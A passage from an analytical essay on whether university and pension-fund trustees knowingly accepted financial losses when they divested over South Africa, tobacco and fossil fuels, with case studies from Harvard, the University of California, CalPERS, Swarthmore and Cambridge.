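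Another argument that the law permits divestment relies on changing investment practice. As You Sow (2020), a shareholder advocacy group, submitted to the US Labor Department a law article arguing that the prudent investor standard depends on investing norms, which change as investors learn. Norms changed this way in the late twentieth century, when new ideas about portfolios led to the current rules. The argument could protect a board that thinks climate risk makes oil a bad investment, but such a board expects no loss from divesting.

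The 2021 Restatement also helps mainly with exclusions that cost little. It lets a charity act on social concerns unrelated to its purposes if doing so does not lower expected returns. If doing so probably would lower them, the Restatement takes no position and calls the question difficult and unanswered. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff object that the Restatement cites no authority for the permission it does give, and they call the word "unanswered" misleading, "if not disingenuous".

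Lawyers on both sides accept that a charity may give up some return for its own purpose. They disagree about exclusions that cost little but are made for reasons outside that purpose, and about how broadly to define a university's purpose. Even Joel Dobris, a law professor who favoured divesting from South Africa, acknowledged that a costly divestment might require a change in the law.

### Selective sales over South Africa

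Boards that faced campaigns over apartheid were subject to older versions of these rules but received much the same advice. Most tried to divest without losing money. A 1988 survey by the Africa Fund, an anti-apartheid group, counted 155 universities that had at least partly divested. About two-thirds had sold only their shares in companies that refused to sign the Sullivan Principles, a pledge against discrimination in South African workplaces. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff report that by the 1990s Harvard had sold its shares in only 15 companies, and Yale in 17.

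Blake Grossman and William Sharpe calculated in 1986 that a selective sale of this kind would leave the usual measures of a portfolio's risk and return unchanged. But Ennis and Parkhill (1986), in *South African Divestment*, found that selling the shares of every company with South African operations concentrated portfolios. A fund that did so would have swapped large international companies for smaller domestic ones. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff think the selective sales were plausibly lawful, because they cost little and because Congress and many states had condemned apartheid, but they consider a complete sale almost impossible to defend.

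Harvard's president, Derek Bok, refused to divest fully from companies operating in South Africa. He argued that divestment would cost the portfolio money, that Harvard was not divesting from other repressive countries, and that the shares' new owners would probably care less about apartheid. Harvard kept most of its shares and used its shareholder votes to press companies to adopt fairer practices. The portion of Yale's endowment invested in companies operating in South Africa fell from 21 percent to 3 percent by 1991, largely because companies left the country after Congress imposed sanctions in 1986 rather than because the trustees sold shares. Neither university knowingly accepted a material cost.

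### The University of California's indemnity

The University of California's regents went much further, but only after hearing in public what it would cost. The Los Angeles Times' *Could Be Liable for Divestment Losses, UC Regents Advised* reports that at a June 1985 hearing the university's treasurer, Herbert Gordon, estimated that selling its holdings in companies with South African ties would cost about $100 million and probably lower returns afterwards. The general counsel, Donald Reidhaar, advised that a broad divestment would probably be illegal because of that cost. When the governor questioned him, he said there was "a possibility" that individual regents could be sued.

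The regents had particular reason to worry, because 78 percent of their $6.3 billion portfolio was the university staff pension fund, whose members had their own claims on it. Reidhaar suggested selling only their holdings in companies that had done too little for their Black workers. All but about two of the 33 companies concerned had signed the Sullivan Principles, so this would have cost very little. That month the regents rejected full divestment and set up an advisory committee, whose work led to the sale of $12.3 million of securities in one company, Eaton.

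Other public funds were getting similar advice. A file kept by the Alaska Legislature shows that the Illinois teachers' pension fund opposed divestment legislation as a violation of its fiduciary duty. A 1984 law required a fund for public employees in Washington, D.C., to divest fully within three years.

In July 1986 California's governor, George Deukmejian, who had vetoed a divestment bill the year before and was seeking re-election, asked the regents to sell all their holdings in companies with South African ties. They agreed by 13 votes to 9, as Diepenbrock reported in *Officials Disagree over Effect of UC Divestment on South Africa*. The university would sell $3.1 billion in 29 companies, about a third of its portfolio, over several years. Gordon now put the one-time cost at about $120 million; Schanzenbach and Sitkoff give $118 million. Gordon added that the companies with South African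 ties had outperformed the others by more than $200 million.

The estimated cost had not fallen since Reidhaar called such a sale probably illegal, but the plan would now take effect only if the state protected the regents from personal liability. Deukmejian had added this condition to calm several of them, and he signed the protection into law that September. Public.Law's *Government Code section 16641* (1994) reproduces a later version, which kept the protection when California repealed its South Africa investment law. The state promised to pay, from its general budget, any claim, loss or legal cost that fell on the regents, their staff or their investment managers because of a decision not to invest in companies with South African operations. The Los Angeles Times' *Divestiture Stand of UC Board Called Spinelessness* reports that the president of MIT, which had refused to divest, accused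 the regents of "spinelessness" for insisting on the protection.

The regents' caution was reasonable. Directors who knowingly take part in a corporate trustee's breach of trust can be liable for the loss along with the trustee. State laws that shield unpaid directors may not protect those who were reckless or grossly negligent, and Schanzenbach and Sitkoff think divesting "in the teeth of legal or financial advice" might count as either. The regents had received both legal and financial advice against divesting, with reporters present.

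This is the closest case in the South African campaign to trustees knowingly accepting a financial loss. The regents voted for the sale despite a forecast loss of $118 million, which was 3.8 percent of what they planned to sell and 1.2 percent of the whole portfolio. They kept to the policy, but the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that the university would miss its deadline for completing the sales.

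The case is a weak precedent for accepting a loss for a charitable purpose. Deukmejian argued for selling the shares because South Africa oppressed its Black majority. He did not claim that the sale would improve teaching, research or the pensions of retired staff. Most of the money was in the pension fund, not a charity's endowment. If the costs fell in the same proportions as the 1985 portfolio, the part outside the pension fund would have borne about $26 million. The regents accepted a loss for the funds, while the state's indemnity covered the legal risk of having caused it. The indemnity protected people who might be sued, but did not by itself repay the funds for brokers' commissions.

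Penn State's trustees also voted for complete divestment, by 20 to 1 in September 1987 (*Board of Trustees votes to divest in companies doing business in South Africa*), although Schanzenbach and Sitkoff found no complete divestment on a substantial scale by 1988 besides California's. The California regents treated the indemnity as a model in 2006, when they voted to sell holdings in companies with ties to the Sudanese government during the Darfur war. They again made the sale depend on state protection because, according to UCSF (2006), they were making the decision on "non-financial criteria".

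## Decisions on tobacco shares at universities and Californian public funds

Excluding tobacco was a bigger step for a university than most of the sales over South Africa. A board that dropped a few companies for refusing to sign the Sullivan Principles could buy others in the same industries, but excluding tobacco meant giving up a whole industry, and a very profitable one. The legal case was also weaker. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff point out that Congress and many states had condemned apartheid, while in the 1990s most students could legally buy cigarettes and many universities let them smoke on campus.

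Most universities kept their tobacco shares. Harvard and the City University of New York announced sales in 1990, followed by Johns Hopkins in 1991, Michigan in 2000, the University of California in 2001 and Dartmouth in 2012. Yale and the University of Pennsylvania considered selling but decided against it. The University of California and CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, provide the best evidence about cost because both measured their losses and stayed divested.

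### Harvard's two explanations

In the spring of 1988 a Catholic order in Milwaukee sponsored a shareholder resolution that asked Philip Morris and RJR Nabisco to report on how they promoted cigarettes in developing countries. Harvard owned shares in both companies. Its advisory committee on shareholder responsibility, a panel of faculty, students and administrators, took up the issue, and in July the university wrote to the companies asking for an explanation.

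*Tobacco Divestment Weighed* (Bernstein, 1988), an article in the student newspaper, described the committee's thinking. Harvard already refused to own shares in businesses such as gambling, and some committee members thought cigarettes belonged in the same category. Philip Morris maintained that nobody had conclusively proved that smoking caused chronic disease. The committee wrote that a university committed to the scientific method, and to the work of its own hospitals and laboratories, could not take this claim seriously. This was probably the closest anyone at Harvard came to linking tobacco shares with the university's own purpose.

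Harvard decided in September 1989 to sell its tobacco shares and finished in March 1990. Harvard University's *Harvard's Investment Policy with Regard to Tobacco* gives two reasons. Some companies had not supplied the information, and others had decided not to follow the World Health Organization's marketing code or disputed that tobacco caused disease, so Harvard concluded that it could not change their marketing by remaining a shareholder. It also did not want to be associated with companies whose products created "a substantial and unjustified risk of harm to human health". Later in 1990 the university adopted a rule against buying such shares again.

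According to that statement, both of Harvard's shareholder committees gave the issue "extensive consideration." Derek Bok, the university's president at the time, gave a different account in a 2024 book, cited by Schanzenbach and Sitkoff, about criticisms of leading American universities. He recalled that his wife had suggested selling the shares and that he had acted on her suggestion later the same day. He thought that trying to stop the companies from making cigarettes would have been fruitless. He simply believed that Harvard should not make money from a product that did so much harm.

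Both accounts may be partly true. Bernstein's article confirms that the committees were writing to the companies a year before the decision, so Bok may have remembered only the last step, or his wife's suggestion may have settled a stalled review. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff regard Bok's version as nearly an admission that Harvard breached its duties of loyalty and prudence, because he acted for a reason outside the university's purpose and nobody assessed the cost. The letters weaken the charge that Harvard acted on a whim, but they don't answer the charge about cost, because the committees had focused on whether the companies behaved ethically and neither account includes an estimate of what Harvard would lose.

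Harvard had finished selling its tobacco shares by May 1990, when, according to Lewin (1990), in *Harvard and CUNY Shedding Stocks in Tobacco*, physicians at its school of public health ran an advertisement on the campus radio station pressing Bok to sell. The advertisement may explain why the university made the sale public that month, in a letter from Bok to three students, but it cannot explain the sale. The anti-smoking physician Blum nevertheless credited the physicians with influencing the decision in *Colleges Must Eliminate Tobacco Stocks From Their Portfolios*. He also wrote that Harvard acted after a newspaper pointed out that it owned tobacco shares while collecting $54 million in research grants from the National Cancer Institute.

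Harvard would not disclose how much tobacco stock it had sold. Gregory Connolly, a Massachusetts health official, estimated that its holdings had been worth about $25 million in 1987 and would be worth at least twice that by 1990. Fifty million dollars was roughly 1 percent of Harvard's endowment of about $4.7 billion. If tobacco shares then beat the rest of the portfolio by 3 percentage points a year, selling $50 million of them would have cost Harvard $1.5 million a year, or about 0.03 percent of the endowment.

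### City University of New York and Johns Hopkins

The City University of New York sold a larger share of its portfolio after much less discussion. On 21 May 1990 its trustees voted 9 to 2 to sell about $3.5 million of tobacco shares, nearly 6 percent of a $60 million portfolio. Harold Jacobs, a trustee, told Lewin that tobacco had never been on the agenda before. Edith Everett, the board's vice chairman, had persuaded the others. Blum quotes her argument that a shareholder is a partner in the company, and that a university's "educational leadership" is in doubt if its partner sets out to addict young people. Everett and her husband were also on the board of the Tobacco Divestment Project, a campaign group formed earlier that month.

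With the same 3-point gap in returns, the sale would have cost the university $105,000 a year. Relative to the size of the fund, that is more than five times Harvard's loss, and it is about 3.6 percent of what a $60 million portfolio pays out at a 4.9 percent spending rate. A board would notice a loss of that size. Everett's argument was also more directly about education, a university's purpose, than Harvard's statement was. But Lewin and Blum report no discussion of cost, and if the trustees never considered a loss, they did not knowingly accept one.

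Johns Hopkins gave the best reason of any university for excluding tobacco shares. In 1991 its trustees declared that owning them was "incompatible with the university's mission" of spreading knowledge about how to treat and prevent disease. Public health had long been among the university's main activities, so its position resembled that of the cancer charity in Nicholls's example. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff, who report no estimate of the exclusion's cost, accept that the argument could work for gifts tied to public health, but not for a gift to support research in classics. The university, however, applied the exclusion to its whole endowment.

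Harvard would have found that argument hard to make. Its school of public health accepted research money from the tobacco industry until 2002, and its medical school until 2004. The university allowed tobacco on campus until 2014. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff think a campus ban would have been easier to defend legally than selling the shares, and probably more effective. They reason that a ban would have been a decision about running the university, not about investing its money.

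### Schelling's objection

While Harvard was still deciding, Bernstein asked Thomas Schelling for his opinion. Schelling, an economist who later won a Nobel prize, ran an institute on smoking policy at Harvard. He doubted that selling the shares would make any difference to the cigarette companies. He thought it would be a nice symbolic gesture if it didn't cost too much, but if it cost a lot, the money would be better spent on an anti-smoking campaign.

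A rough comparison supports him. Blum put the annual budget of the federal Office on Smoking and Health at barely $3 million in 1990. If selling its tobacco shares cost Harvard $1.5 million a year, the university could have kept them and increased the office's budget by half by donating the extra returns.

Schelling's argument is a problem for anyone looking for precedents, because he would have advised against the divestments that cost enough to matter. But he assumed that the aim was to reduce smoking. Bok did not expect the sale to do that and wanted only to stop Harvard profiting from cigarettes, which an anti-smoking campaign would not achieve. However, it is difficult to think of anything else a university spends money on purely to avoid profiting from harm, so Bok's reason is hard to defend under the expenditure test.

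Johns Hopkins could answer Schelling a little better. A university that teaches people how to avoid disease might lose credibility by owning tobacco shares, and a campaign would not restore it. But its trustees would still have had to consider how much credibility the university stood to lose and whether keeping it was worth the returns they gave up.

### The refusals at Yale and Penn

Yale's Advisory Committee on Investor Responsibility considered selling in 1991 and came to much the same view as Schelling. It called a sale a "one-time symbolic act" that would end whatever influence Yale had over the companies. The committee also expected a "non-trivial cost" from lower returns and reduced diversification. It said this would fall on Yale's educational and community work, including the promotion of public health, which Johns Hopkins had given as its reason for selling.

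In the passage that Schanzenbach and Sitkoff quote, the committee did not estimate that cost. Of the four universities that made decisions between 1989 and 1991, only Yale is on record as expecting a cost, and only Yale kept its shares. Four cases are too few to show that boards generally sell when they ignore the cost and refuse when they consider it, though these four fit that pattern.

The University of Pennsylvania's trustees refused to sell its tobacco shares in June 2014, and cost had little to do with their decision. In announcing it, the university described the tobacco shares it owned directly as "negligible", so selling them would have cost almost nothing. Its rules allowed divestment only over a "moral evil" that caused substantial social injury, and only if the companies had an undeniable link to that evil and the campus supported the sale by broad consensus. The trustees took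 moral evil to mean something like genocide or apartheid, and decided that making and selling a legal, regulated product did not qualify. They added that donors expected their gifts to support academic work and not other causes, however worthy.

Penn's trustees then adopted a policy close to the one they had rejected. The investment office would tell new outside managers that the university did not intend them to hold tobacco shares in its name, and would send the campaigners' proposal to existing managers who ran accounts for Penn. Penn would also vote its shares in favor of limits on marketing to minors and in developing countries. A rule for new managers could eventually cover more money than selling a few direct holdings would have. The number of universities that announced a tobacco divestment is therefore a poor guide to how many avoided the shares.

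### Exclusions that lapsed

Most of these universities adopted their exclusions when they owned many shares directly. As they moved money to outside managers and index funds, tobacco shares returned to some portfolios. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff traced what happened at five of the universities.

| University | Exclusion adopted | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 1990 | Owned about $100,000 of tobacco shares through index funds in 2020, judging from the 2 percent of its investments that it disclosed |
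| Johns Hopkins | 1991 | Invests mainly through outside managers; in 2025 a university committee called any divestment "highly impractical" |
| Michigan | 2000 | Managers could hold shares in any investable market in 2023 |
| University of California | 2001 | Still excludes tobacco, partly by running its own index fund |
| Dartmouth | 2012 | Required managers to avoid tobacco in 2018, but held over $225 million in an ordinary S&P 500 fund at the end of 2025 |

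Schanzenbach and Sitkoff consider Harvard's divestment abandoned, though Harvard might reply that it has kept its rule, which prohibits buying stock in tobacco companies and doesn't mention funds that own such stock. They infer the same about Michigan and Johns Hopkins from descriptions of how the universities now invest. They do not describe a vote to allow tobacco investments again at any of the four.

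Fees may explain why an exclusion lapses in this way. If tobacco companies make up half a percent of Dartmouth's $225 million S&P 500 fund, the college owns about $1.1 million of their shares through it. Moving the whole investment into a screened fund, at the extra 9.5 basis points found earlier for one of Fidelity's funds, would cost about $214,000 a year. Few finance committees would recommend paying roughly a fifth of the value of the tobacco shares every year to avoid owning them.

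None of the four has said that cost was the reason, and some may not have noticed that the shares had come back. Whether the reason was cost or oversight, these cases are weak precedents. The exclusions lasted while a university could carry them out by selling a few holdings and not buying them back, and lapsed when keeping them would have required the trustees to pay for special arrangements.

### The University of California's measured loss

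In January 2001 the University of California's regents told their staff to abandon a plan to buy $55 million of tobacco shares. Their professional advisers had warned that excluding the industry would lower the portfolio's expected return for its level of risk. The university moved to index funds in the early 2000s and eventually created its own, which excludes tobacco and fossil fuels. By 2025 that fund held almost 22 percent of the endowment. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff found no comparison of its costs with those of a public index fund.

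In September 2009 the treasurer's office reported to the regents that the tobacco exclusion had led to losses of $377.8 million. The cancelled $55 million purchase cannot account for all of that, because the tobacco shares would have had to rise nearly eightfold in under nine years while their replacements stayed flat. The treasurer's office must have been measuring a larger holding, probably one that included the staff pension fund, so the endowment's part of the loss could be much smaller than the total.

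The regents come closer than any other university board to meeting the conditions for a knowingly accepted cost. They expected some loss because their advisers had warned them of one before they voted. A public report later measured the loss, and they still kept the exclusion, apparently to this day. The university has medical schools, so the regents could have argued, as Johns Hopkins did, that tobacco shares conflicted with its work on health. But nothing in Schanzenbach and Sitkoff's account shows that they did, so it remains unproven that they accepted the loss for a charitable purpose.

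### The vote at CalPERS

CalPERS has the fullest record. It decided in 2000 to stop investing in tobacco companies and began selling its holdings in 2001. In 2015 its consultant, Wilshire Associates, estimated that the policy had cost the pension fund $2 billion to $3 billion, far more than its exclusions over Iran, Sudan or firearms. Fortune (2016) reported that CalPERS had decided to review the ban.

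The fund's investment staff recommended lifting the tobacco ban, but the investment committee voted 9 to 3 on 19 December 2016 to keep it. (Schanzenbach and Sitkoff date this vote to 2006, but it came at the end of the 2016 review.) The committee also extended the ban to outside managers, who had about $550 million in tobacco investments to sell, according to Truth Initiative's *California state pension fund extends tobacco divestment*. The committee included every member of the governing board, so nobody else had to approve the decision.

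The committee members widened the ban even though they knew it had cost about $3 billion and their own staff had advised them to end it. No university board is known to have done anything comparable.

Wilshire calculated the loss by adding up each year's gains and losses, compounded at the rate of return of the whole fund. An old loss therefore keeps growing, as the missing money would have. The annual cost is the total divided by the fund's value, and then by the number of years since January 2001.

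| Loss measured up to | Total | Share of the fund | Share per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | $3.68 billion | 1.25 percent | 0.08 points |
| June 2018 | $3.58 billion | about 1.0 percent | 0.06 points |
| June 2020 | $3.69 billion | 0.95 percent | 0.05 points |

The first total comes from Axios, and the second from Chief Investment Officer's *CalPERS Decision to Divest from Tobacco Is Costly*. Commentators usually quote the third, often as covering 2001 to 2021 because CalPERS published it in March 2021. Its data stop in June 2020, when Wilshire valued the fund at $389 billion.

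A loss of $3.7 billion is large in dollars, but it amounts to 0.05 percentage points a year, close to the 0.04 that Norway's fund has lost on its share portfolio by excluding companies for their products. At the CalPERS rate, the billion-dollar endowment used in earlier examples would lose about $500,000 a year, around 1 percent of its annual spending. At the faster rate of loss up to 2016, it would have lost about $800,000 a year. The CalPERS vote is therefore evidence that a board will keep accepting a loss of about that size, but it provides little evidence about whether a board would accept losing a twelfth of its annual budget, as the invented river charity did.

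### The fund's record since the vote

The total hardly changed between 2016 and 2020 because the ban had started to make money. CalPERS's *Five-Year Divestment Review* (2021) reported that the ban had gained the fund $856 million since the 2016 vote, which roughly offset the growth in the older loss. Like Norway's gains from excluding companies for their conduct, this gain did not test whether the committee members who had voted to keep the ban were willing to lose money, though they could feel it had proved them right.

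Jason Perez, a committee member who wanted higher returns, tried to end the ban in March 2019 and again after the figures to June 2020 were available. *CalPERS Rejects Reinvesting in Tobacco Again*, in the trade magazine Chief Investment Officer, reports that only one other member of the committee of 13 voted with him the second time.

The 2021 review came close to the most useful kind of precedent, in which trustees see the past loss, receive a new forecast and vote again. Staff used five methods to compare what tobacco companies might earn in future. Four favoured the shares, which looked cheap for their profits and paid high, stable dividends, and the fifth was neutral. Staff also listed the risks, including higher taxes, lawsuits in Canada and stricter rules on cigarettes. They concluded that the committee could prudently either keep the ban or end it. Ingram (2021), in *Review of Divestment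 Programs*, wrote on Wilshire's behalf that the choice was the committee's to make. The committee affirmed the ban that March.

Staff did not use this analysis to forecast the loss in dollars, but it can be roughly estimated. Without the ban, the fund would have held about $1.1 billion of tobacco investments in late 2020, when tobacco companies made up 0.52 percent of the world share index it followed. If those investments had beaten the rest of the portfolio by 3 points a year, the ban would have cost about $34 million a year, less than 0.01 percent of the fund. Buying the shares back would have cost between $4 million and $15 million in trading expenses. The committee had lost billions in the past, but the further loss it had to accept in 2021 was very small.

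The ban soon began losing money again. According to Wilshire, it cost $188 million between the March 2021 vote and June 2022, or about 0.04 percent of a $440 billion fund. Wilshire's main figures now begin at the committee's last vote, and Gellhaus (2025), in *Consultant Review of CalPERS Divestments*, lists in an appendix the totals since each exclusion began. Counting from the last vote is sensible for a board deciding what to do next, but the first number the committee sees no longer includes the billions lost before 2021.

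CalPERS still requires staff to analyse every exclusion at least every five years, and the committee can continue one only by a roll-call vote, which records each member's choice. CalPERS (2026) scheduled the next review for November 2026. A charity could copy this procedure to show that it was still knowingly accepting a cost, because each renewal would require an up-to-date estimate and a recorded vote by named trustees.

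### Why a pension fund is an imperfect precedent

Accounts differ on why CalPERS originally excluded tobacco. Axios reports that it did so for public-health reasons. Chief Investment Officer reports that investment staff had concluded that the industry was heading for serious financial trouble. Tobacco companies were facing large lawsuits in 2000. According to the R Street Institute's *CalPERS considers*, CalPERS described the decision as financial, and committee members repeated this at the 2016 meeting.

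If the members believed that, they did not think they were giving up money by keeping the ban. They accepted that the original forecast had been wrong for fifteen years but expected, or hoped, that it would be right from then on. The gains over the next few years show that this view was not absurd.

The nine members also had a legal reason to justify the ban on financial grounds. Under the policy CalPERS (2026) adopted in June, its duties "generally preclude" sacrificing returns for goals not directly related to its operations or benefits. The policy also states that divesting appears "to almost invariably harm investment performance". Under such a rule, a member who wanted to keep the ban because smoking kills people would have been unwise to say so. The published explanations can't show whether the nine members were confident about the finances or were protecting a health policy they could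 not openly defend.

The second possibility would not make the vote a better precedent for charities. Like the mineworkers' scheme in the Cowan case, CalPERS has no health purpose that tobacco shares could conflict with, so trustees who gave up returns for the sake of public health would have been acting outside the fund's purpose. A cancer charity's trustees could give public health as their reason, because protecting health is part of the charity's purpose.

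The loss also fell on different people. CalPERS promises its members pensions of a set amount, so when its investments fall short, the public employers that pay into the fund, and through them taxpayers, cover most of the shortfall. Charities have nobody to make up the difference, so a university or medical foundation that loses 0.05 points a year on an exclusion has that much less to spend on students or research, and its trustees have to be willing to explain the cuts.

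## University decisions on fossil-fuel shares

The fossil-fuel campaign asked universities to sell their shares in a much larger industry than tobacco, after most of them had handed their money to outside managers. Boards worried less about missing oil profits than about losing those managers. In 2013 and 2014, several American colleges published forecasts of what divestment would cost and refused to sell. Between 2019 and 2021, some of these colleges and other universities announced sales, and most argued that the shares had become a bad investment. Many chose narrow exclusions that let them keep their managers, so the earlier forecasts of losses were never tested.

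### The forecasts behind the refusals

Harvard refused to divest from fossil fuels in October 2013. Its president, Drew Faust, wrote in the *Fossil Fuel Divestment Statement* that leaving a major sector of the economy would come at "a substantial economic cost", especially for a large endowment that relied on pooled funds, but she gave no figure. The endowment paid for more than a third of Harvard's annual spending. Faust also objected that donors had given the money for academic aims, "not to serve other purposes, however worthy", a reason that did not depend on any financial forecast.

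Swarthmore, a Pennsylvania college with a $1.5 billion endowment, estimated that divestment would cost it $200 million over 10 years. Chris Niemczewski, who chaired the board's investment committee, and Suzanne Welsh, the treasurer, prepared the estimate for an open meeting in May 2013, but about 100 students entered the room and halted the presentation. The student newspaper, The Daily Gazette, then obtained the charts from Welsh and published them in *Swarthmore Pegs Cost of Divestment at $200 Million Over 10 Years* (2013).

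The college had $660 million in commingled funds, which pool many investors' money, so no single investor can remove a company from them. To divest, the college would have to leave all of these funds. Over the previous ten years, its share managers had beaten index funds by 1.7 to 1.8 percentage points a year. Niemczewski and Welsh assumed that the money would move to a customised index fund without fossil fuels and that the college would lose this margin. The loss came to $11.2 million in the first year and, with compounding, $203.8 million after ten years. The calculation took almost no account of future returns on oil shares.

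Swarthmore College's board refused to divest that September. In *An Open Letter on Divestment*, its chair, Gil Kemp, estimated that divestment could cost the college $10 million to $15 million a year and wrote that the board was "not prepared to accept" the resulting cuts in scholarships, faculty and courses. The board reconsidered in 2015 and refused again. This time, in *Sustainability and Investment Policy*, Kemp gave a range of $10 million to $20 million a year. The college expected a little over $70 million from the endowment for its next budget, so the loss would have been roughly a seventh to a quarter of that.

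Pomona College in California decided against full divestment after asking its investment consultant, Cambridge Associates, to forecast the effects. According to The Student Life's *Pomona Opts Not to Divest*, the consultants expected the endowment to miss about $485 million of growth over ten years, leaving the college with $6.6 million less to spend each year. Commingled funds held more than 90 percent of the money, and most of the expected loss came from having to leave the best of them. The trustees also rejected a narrower option, which was to exclude fossil fuels only from the accounts that managers ran for Pomona alone, at an estimated cost of $9 million over the decade. Several of those accounts already excluded tobacco. The president, David Oxtoby, conceded that the college had not worked out what it would have to cut.

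Wellesley College, near Boston, considered a smaller proposal. Its chief investment officer, Deborah Kuenstner, told The Wellesley News that three managers held fossil-fuel shares in accounts they ran for the college. Together they managed 6 percent of the endowment and had beaten the market by about 1.75 percentage points a year. One of them owned only about twenty stocks, and Kuenstner expected managers with so few holdings to drop Wellesley as a client if it ruled out any stocks. Losing the three managers' excess returns would cost the college $1.6 million a year.

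*Divestment at Wellesley College?*, a student's later account from the Rachel Carson Council, values the shares at $8 million. Avoiding them would have cost Wellesley a fifth of their value every year. The investment office put the cost of leaving fossil fuels completely at $15 million a year. In March 2014 the board rejected both options, and the president, H. Kim Bottomly, explained in Wellesley Magazine that "the cost to Wellesley would be high" and the effect on the companies inconsequential.

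Tufts University asked a group of eleven students, faculty, administrators and trustees to consider whether it should divest from fossil-fuel companies, and the group asked the university's investment office to forecast the effect. Even the most conservative model projected a loss of $75 million in market value over five years, according to Tufts University's *Statement on Divestment from Fossil Fuel Companies* (2014). Less than 2 percent of Tufts's assets were in fossil-fuel companies, but divesting would have meant replacing the managers of about 60 percent of its investments. At the average spending rate in the NACUBO survey, $75 million would provide about $3.7 million a year. The trustees accepted the group's advice not to sell. The group's report, *Recommendations of the Tufts Divestment Working Group*, records a strongly held minority view that the university could divest soon without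 serious harm.

### How much weight the forecasts can bear

All of these forecasts came from investment staff, trustees or consultants who had helped to choose the outside managers, and all assumed that those managers would keep beating the market. Niemczewski and Welsh admitted that "determining a specific cost is not possible". Halving the assumed margin over the market would halve the forecast cost.

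Students criticized the choice of replacement. Pat Walsh, a member of Swarthmore's campaign group, Mountain Justice, commented under the Gazette article that the college could join other institutions in asking for a pooled fund without fossil fuels, as investors had done over South Africa. Swarthmore Phoenix's *Letter-to-the-Editor* (2013) put the full forecast, including the accounts run for Swarthmore alone, at $264.4 million. It also argued that fossil-free index funds earned more than enough to cover the college's 4.25 percent spending target. As in the Sainsbury trustees' case, though, meeting a target does not show that an exclusion costs nothing.

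IPAA (2016), the trade association of independent American oil producers, reprinted several of the colleges' figures beside an industry-funded study by Daniel Fischel, a law professor, who estimated that excluding energy shares lowered returns by 0.7 percentage points a year over fifty years. In another industry-funded study, Bessembinder (2016) estimated that trading and compliance would cost an endowment between 2 and 12 percent of its value over twenty years. The sponsors had an interest in high numbers, but the colleges had reached theirs independently.

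Swarthmore's board twice refused to divest when it expected to lose about as large a share of its spending as the invented river charity did, or more. The managers thought divestment would be useless, and Kemp wrote that the choice would have been "much tougher" if they had thought it would change the companies or galvanise officials. The refusals are not examples of trustees knowingly accepting a material loss, but they also don't show how the managers would have treated an expensive policy that they expected to work.

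Swarthmore had earlier sold its South African holdings on principle, which by Welsh's account cost the college $2.2 million. In 1991 the board then told its investment committee to seek the best long-term financial results "rather than to pursue other social objectives", because it feared a stream of further demands. Chief Investment Officer's *Swarthmore Endowment Will Not Divest from Fossil Fuels* reports that students later voted by 87 percent to remove that rule, but the board kept it.

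### Cambridge's study and the plan that avoided its forecast

The University of Cambridge is the clearest example of a board publishing a large forecast loss and then finding a way to avoid it. In 2019 a motion from its governing body led the university to commission a study of divestment. In the resulting paper, *Divestment*, Quigley, Bugden and Odgers (2020) found little evidence that a global index portfolio without fossil fuels would do worse than one with them. Anthony Odgers was the university's chief financial officer.

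The university's endowment fund, however, relied on outside managers it selected, and had 2.8 percent of its £3.5 billion, or £98 million, in fossil-fuel companies. The investment office advised that excluding these companies completely would force it to abandon this model and lose the 1.2 percentage points a year by which the fund had beaten the market. That came to about £40 million a year. The university owned £2.5 billion of the fund, so its share of the loss would have been about £30 million a year, a third of the £88 million it had received from the fund in the previous financial year.

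The University of Cambridge's *Council statement on the report Divestment* (2020) records the decision of the university's executive council to reduce fossil-fuel exposure to about 0.5 percent or lower by 2030, "in a manner consistent with the Fund's successful investment model". Within three months, the fund would leave managers who specialised in conventional energy, but it would keep its other managers. By accepting perhaps £17 million of remaining holdings, the council avoided a forecast cost of £40 million a year.

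Cambridge's vice-chancellor, Stephen Toope, gave an openly ethical reason for the plan, calling it a response to "a pressing environmental and moral need" in the University of Cambridge's *Cambridge to divest from fossil fuels with 'net zero' plan*. Few other universities have both a published estimate of a large loss and a stated reason other than money. But the estimate was for a policy Cambridge did not adopt, and the council still expected the investment office to meet its duty to maximise returns.

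### The sales that boards called prudent

American universities that sold their fossil-fuel shares in these years mostly gave financial reasons. In September 2019 Jagdeep Singh Bachher, chief investment officer of the University of California, and Richard Sherman, who chaired the regents' investments committee, announced that the endowment and pension fund would divest from fossil fuels. The Los Angeles Times article *UC becomes nation’s largest university to divest fully from fossil fuels* (2020) quotes their explanation: "Our job is to make money for the University of California". They expected to be able to do that without investing in the industry.

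By May 2020 the University of California had sold more than $1 billion of fossil-fuel assets, under 1 percent of the $126 billion it managed. Bachher called the industry "an unacceptable financial risk" in the university's *UC’s investment portfolios fossil free; clean energy investments top $1 billion*. The endowment accounted for about $150 million of the sale. If oil companies had then beaten the rest of the portfolio by 3 percentage points a year, the endowment would have lost $4.5 million a year, or 0.03 percentage points of return, about the same rate as Norway's fund.

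Harvard changed its position within six months. In an interview on 18 March 2021 its president, Lawrence Bacow, defended the fossil-fuel investments as "consistent with our charitable mission as well as our fiduciary obligations". On 9 September he wrote that, given the need to decarbonise the economy and Harvard's duties as a fiduciary, "we do not believe such investments are prudent". Schanzenbach and Sitkoff summarise this as a move from calling divestment a breach of duty to calling it an obligation. The March quotation does not imply that divestment would be a breach, since trustees may be free either to keep an investment or to sell it, but it still contradicts the September statement.

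Trustees who sell an investment because they think it imprudent expect the charity to gain, so they are not accepting a loss. Their reason for selling also no longer holds if the forecast changes. Bachher told The Triton (*University of California goes fossil free*, 2020) that his office saw oil and gas as "a financial risk or a financial opportunity", and an investor who takes that view should buy the shares back when they look cheap. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff argue that the law requires a board relying on risk and return to keep checking whether the exclusion is still prudent.

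Campaigners reply that prudence was only the legally safe way to describe a moral decision. Williams and LeQuesne (2019), in *The University of California Finally Has Divested From Fossil Fuels*, accused the university's investment managers of trying to erase the campaign of more than six years that had forced the decision. A UCLA Faculty Association blog post (2019) called the financial explanation "a bit disingenuous", but acknowledged that openly departing from fiduciary duty might have put the funds' tax status at risk. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff could not find the risk analysis behind the sale and also doubt the stated reason. Harvard's September letter began by calling climate change the most consequential threat facing humanity. Six months is also a short time for an industry's long-term prospects to change.

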